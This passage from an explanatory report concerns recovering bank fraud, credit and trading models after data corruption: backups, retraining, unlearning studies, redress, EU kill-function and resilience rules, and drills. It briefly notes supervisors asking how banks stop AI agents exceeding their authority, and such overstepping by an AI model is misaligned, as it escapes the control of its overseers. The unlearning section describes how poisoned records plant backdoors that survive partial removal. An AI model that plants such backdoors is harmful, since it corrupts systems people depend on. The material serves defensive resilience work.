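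The oldest one still works as a temporary replacement because it had seen only 15 days of them, and it scores the marketplace purchases at 25%. This is partly luck. If attackers had planted the 250-payment backdoor on the first day, every surviving version would contain it. A clean version survives only if

time the bank keeps versions > time from corruption to discovery

The bank can't know how long it will take to discover a problem with a model. For a credit model, whose labels arrive after a year or more, 30 days of saved versions would be almost useless. The bank could keep nightly versions for a month, weekly ones for six months and monthly ones for two years. That is about 70 versions, compared with 730 if it kept every nightly version for two years. It would also have to keep the software that runs them and a history of the training data that shows each label before and after any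 change.

A clean version from two months ago would not have been trained on scams that have appeared since. The bank could train a new model on only the 45 clean days before the corruption, but this would leave out the same scams. The bank can do better in this incident by correcting the labels. A model retrained on the corrected data scores the marketplace purchases at about 26%, not the original 30%, because some customers haven't yet noticed frauds from the past two weeks.

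Retraining a faulty model has to start from fresh parameters, or the old error could persist. But retraining can't recover data the firm never collected because of the error, such as whether applicants wrongly refused loans would have repaid.

### Can a model unlearn bad records?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It began largely as a way to meet privacy requests, but a firm might also use it to remove the effects of poisoned data.

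Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested seven unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model that rated film reviews. Some methods continue training on the clean records, some reverse the training steps for the poisoned ones, and others retrain only the last layers of the network. The researchers made the task easier than it would be for a firm by giving each method an exact list of the poisoned records. They let each method use up to 10% of the computing used in the original training.

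No method removed every kind of poison. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images out of 50,000 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. The best unlearning method raised it to 86.7%, but retraining without the poisoned images reached 89.2% with the same amount of computing, and 87.0% with a fifth of it. Several other methods left the classifier worse than before. One method was somewhat effective against poison aimed at particular images, but it reduced ordinary accuracy by well over ten percentage points.

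Unlearning methods make small adjustments to a model's parameters, which may be enough to remove one customer's data but not to undo a poisoning attack. A likely reason is that poisoned records move the parameters much further than ordinary records do.

Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied considerably with the type of attack and its setting. One method maintained accuracy when removing 2,500 false labels, but not 5,000. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) reported more success with a method that doesn't need the original training data. It uses a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption to estimate how the corruption changed the model's parameters, then subtracts that change. This almost eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy, and recovered much of the performance lost to false labels. But a firm would need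 to know what kind of corruption to imitate.

*Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (Magalhães, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents an unlearning method for XGBoost, a widely used model built from many decision trees. On tables of computer network records, the method was much faster than retraining and kept performance close to the original model's. Many fraud models use similar trees and tables. However, good accuracy after unlearning doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone.

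Finding the bad records may be harder than removing them. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get rapidly worse when the firm has identified less than 80% of the corrupted records. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining has the same weakness, because any poison the firm missed goes into the new model. If the card bank finds 200 of the 250 backdoor payments and retrains without them, the remaining 50 are enough to keep the backdoor working, as in the section on screening. The bank would do better to remove everything from the ten accounts involved than to pick out suspicious payments one at a time.

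Deleting only some of an attacker's records can even cause harm. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes attackers who plant records that have little effect until someone deletes some of them.

The card bank has no real need for unlearning, because it already retrains from scratch in one night. Unlearning is more attractive for a large language model that would take months and a lot of money to retrain, but the evidence so far doesn't justify relying on it after an attack.

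### Putting things right for customers

The bank can use the repaired model to find customers whom the faulty one harmed. The bank rescores all payments from the 15 days when the marketplace frauds were getting through, and finds 3,000 that it would normally have blocked, about 900 of them fraudulent. At the reporting pace assumed in the first section, fewer than a quarter of the victims would have complained by now. The bank should therefore contact the customers who made the 2,800 or so payments that nobody has reported, instead of waiting for them to notice.

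The bank also owes something to customers whose legitimate payments it blocked during the incident, especially if they missed rent or paid a late fee as a result. It can find these customers only if it has recorded which model version or rule made each decision.

Redress is harder for lending. A lender can rescore the applications it refused because of a faulty model and invite the applicants to reapply, but some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The Bank of England has warned that decisions based on AI models could lead to legal challenges and compensation, and that it may be hard to establish who is liable. If a vendor's update caused the fault, the customer still deals with the bank, which would have to recover the cost from the vendor.

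### What EU law requires

Since January 2018, the EU rule known as RTS 6 has required investment firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality". According to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange or other venue it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order. Without this information, it might have to cancel every order to stop one faulty algorithm. The UK has kept the same wording in *Resilience of Trading Systems*.

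A firm's own systems may be too damaged to cancel its orders. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* therefore requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders at the member's request.

Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so a kill function is useful only if someone uses it early. If Knight had used one after 45 minutes, it would still have held billions of dollars in unwanted positions. A self-learning program could also repeat its mistake after a restart, so the firm needs to freeze or replace the model before it trades again.

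The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers IT failures across the financial sector. It requires firms to have plans for keeping critical functions running and responding to incidents. A supplementary rule requires these plans to specify the conditions for activating and deactivating them, according to Springlex's *Article 26 ICT response and recovery plans* (2024). A threshold such as 170 reference frauds would be one such condition.

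Article 12 of the Act requires a firm to decide which data to back up, and how often, based on how critical the data are. The firm must also test its backup and recovery procedures, according to Springlex's *Article 12 Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods*. After an incident, it must check and reconcile its data to make sure they are intact, according to Cyberday's *Article 12*. The comparison that revealed the card bank's missing labels was this kind of reconciliation.

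These duties suit a system that has crashed or lost data better than one that has learned something false. A nightly backup copies false labels along with true ones, so a bank could restore the previous day's version of its fraud model within an hour and still have a corrupted model.

### What supervisors asked in 2026

In October 2026, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC were asking banks how they could shut down autonomous systems and what stopped AI agents from exceeding their authority, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The agencies were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

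European supervisors concentrated more on recovery. In July, the European Central Bank gave lenders until the end of October to produce plans for dealing with AI-enabled cyber threats, including better backups. Euro-zone banks also had to work out where they and their suppliers used AI and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One source said some firms still had significant gaps. British supervisors encouraged the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, a backup system entirely separate from a bank's main technology.

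Most of this work concerns cyberattacks and agents, not poisoned training data. A separate recovery system would be valuable if attackers disabled a bank's computers, but not if the bank had been copying poisoned data into it every night. The work on controlled shutdown is more useful for self-learning models, because a bank can't safely switch off a model, whatever the reason, unless it can list the systems that depend on it.

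### An exercise to test the plan

The card bank could test its plan in a copy of its systems. An exercise team would secretly change some fraud labels from the past 45 days, replay the nightly retraining, and give the staff on duty only the alarm. In the exercise, one of the two department heads would be unavailable, and the first old version of the model that staff try to restore would fail to load.

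The team measures how long staff take to freeze learning, choose a fallback, find the date the corruption began and produce a repaired model. Reasonable targets might be 15 minutes, two hours, one day and three days, respectively. Because the team also has the original labels, it can train the model the bank would have had without the corruption, which a bank could never do after a real attack. If the repaired model blocks at least 98% of the payments that this clean model blocks, the repair has probably worked.

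In some exercises, the team should simulate a real change in fraud instead, so that the right response is to let the model learn. Otherwise staff would learn that freezing the model always earns a good mark. The bank should also use its fallback for a small share of live payments a few times a year, since a simulation may not reveal that the phone lines can't handle the extra calls.

Exercises carry their own risks. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with artificial data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC. Knight fixed that problem but didn't review its wider controls, and the much larger loss came less than a year later.

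### Could stopping models make a market shock worse?

A circuit breaker automatically stops a program or a whole market when some measure crosses a preset limit. The main objection to using circuit breakers on trading models is that many firms might stop trading at once, just when others need someone to trade with.

Suppose ten firms use programs that each buy $10 million of shares for every 1% that the price falls. If a pension fund sells $50 million of shares, the price falls by 0.5%. If a bad data feed has made six of the programs stop, the same sale pushes the price down by 1.25%. And if the other four stop automatically after a 1% fall, none of the programs is left to buy the last $10 million of shares.

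The objection is strongest when the circuit breakers respond to market prices, because every firm sees the same prices, and much weaker when they respond to a firm's own errors. A program that compared the orders leaving Knight's system with those entering it would have stopped only Knight. Leaving Knight's program on harmed others. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

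Even internal errors can occur at several firms at once if the firms share a supplier. The Bank of England has warned that an outage of widely used AI models could leave many firms unable to make time-critical payments. It cited a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted banking and payment services in July 2024.

Firms can reduce the danger by stopping in stages. A trading program could first halve the size of its orders, then stop taking new positions while still making trades that reduce its risk, and shut down completely only if the problem continues. This would be too slow for a fault like Knight's, so a firm would still need an immediate stop for orders it can't explain.

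A halt by the exchange avoids one of the problems, because it stops buyers and sellers together and gives people time to check the news, as Nasdaq's halt did for United Airlines. But people who urgently need to sell can't do so during the halt. Supervisors could make such halts less necessary by asking trading firms for their shutdown limits in confidence. If eight of the ten largest firms planned to stop after the same 1% fall, supervisors could ask some of them to choose a different limit.
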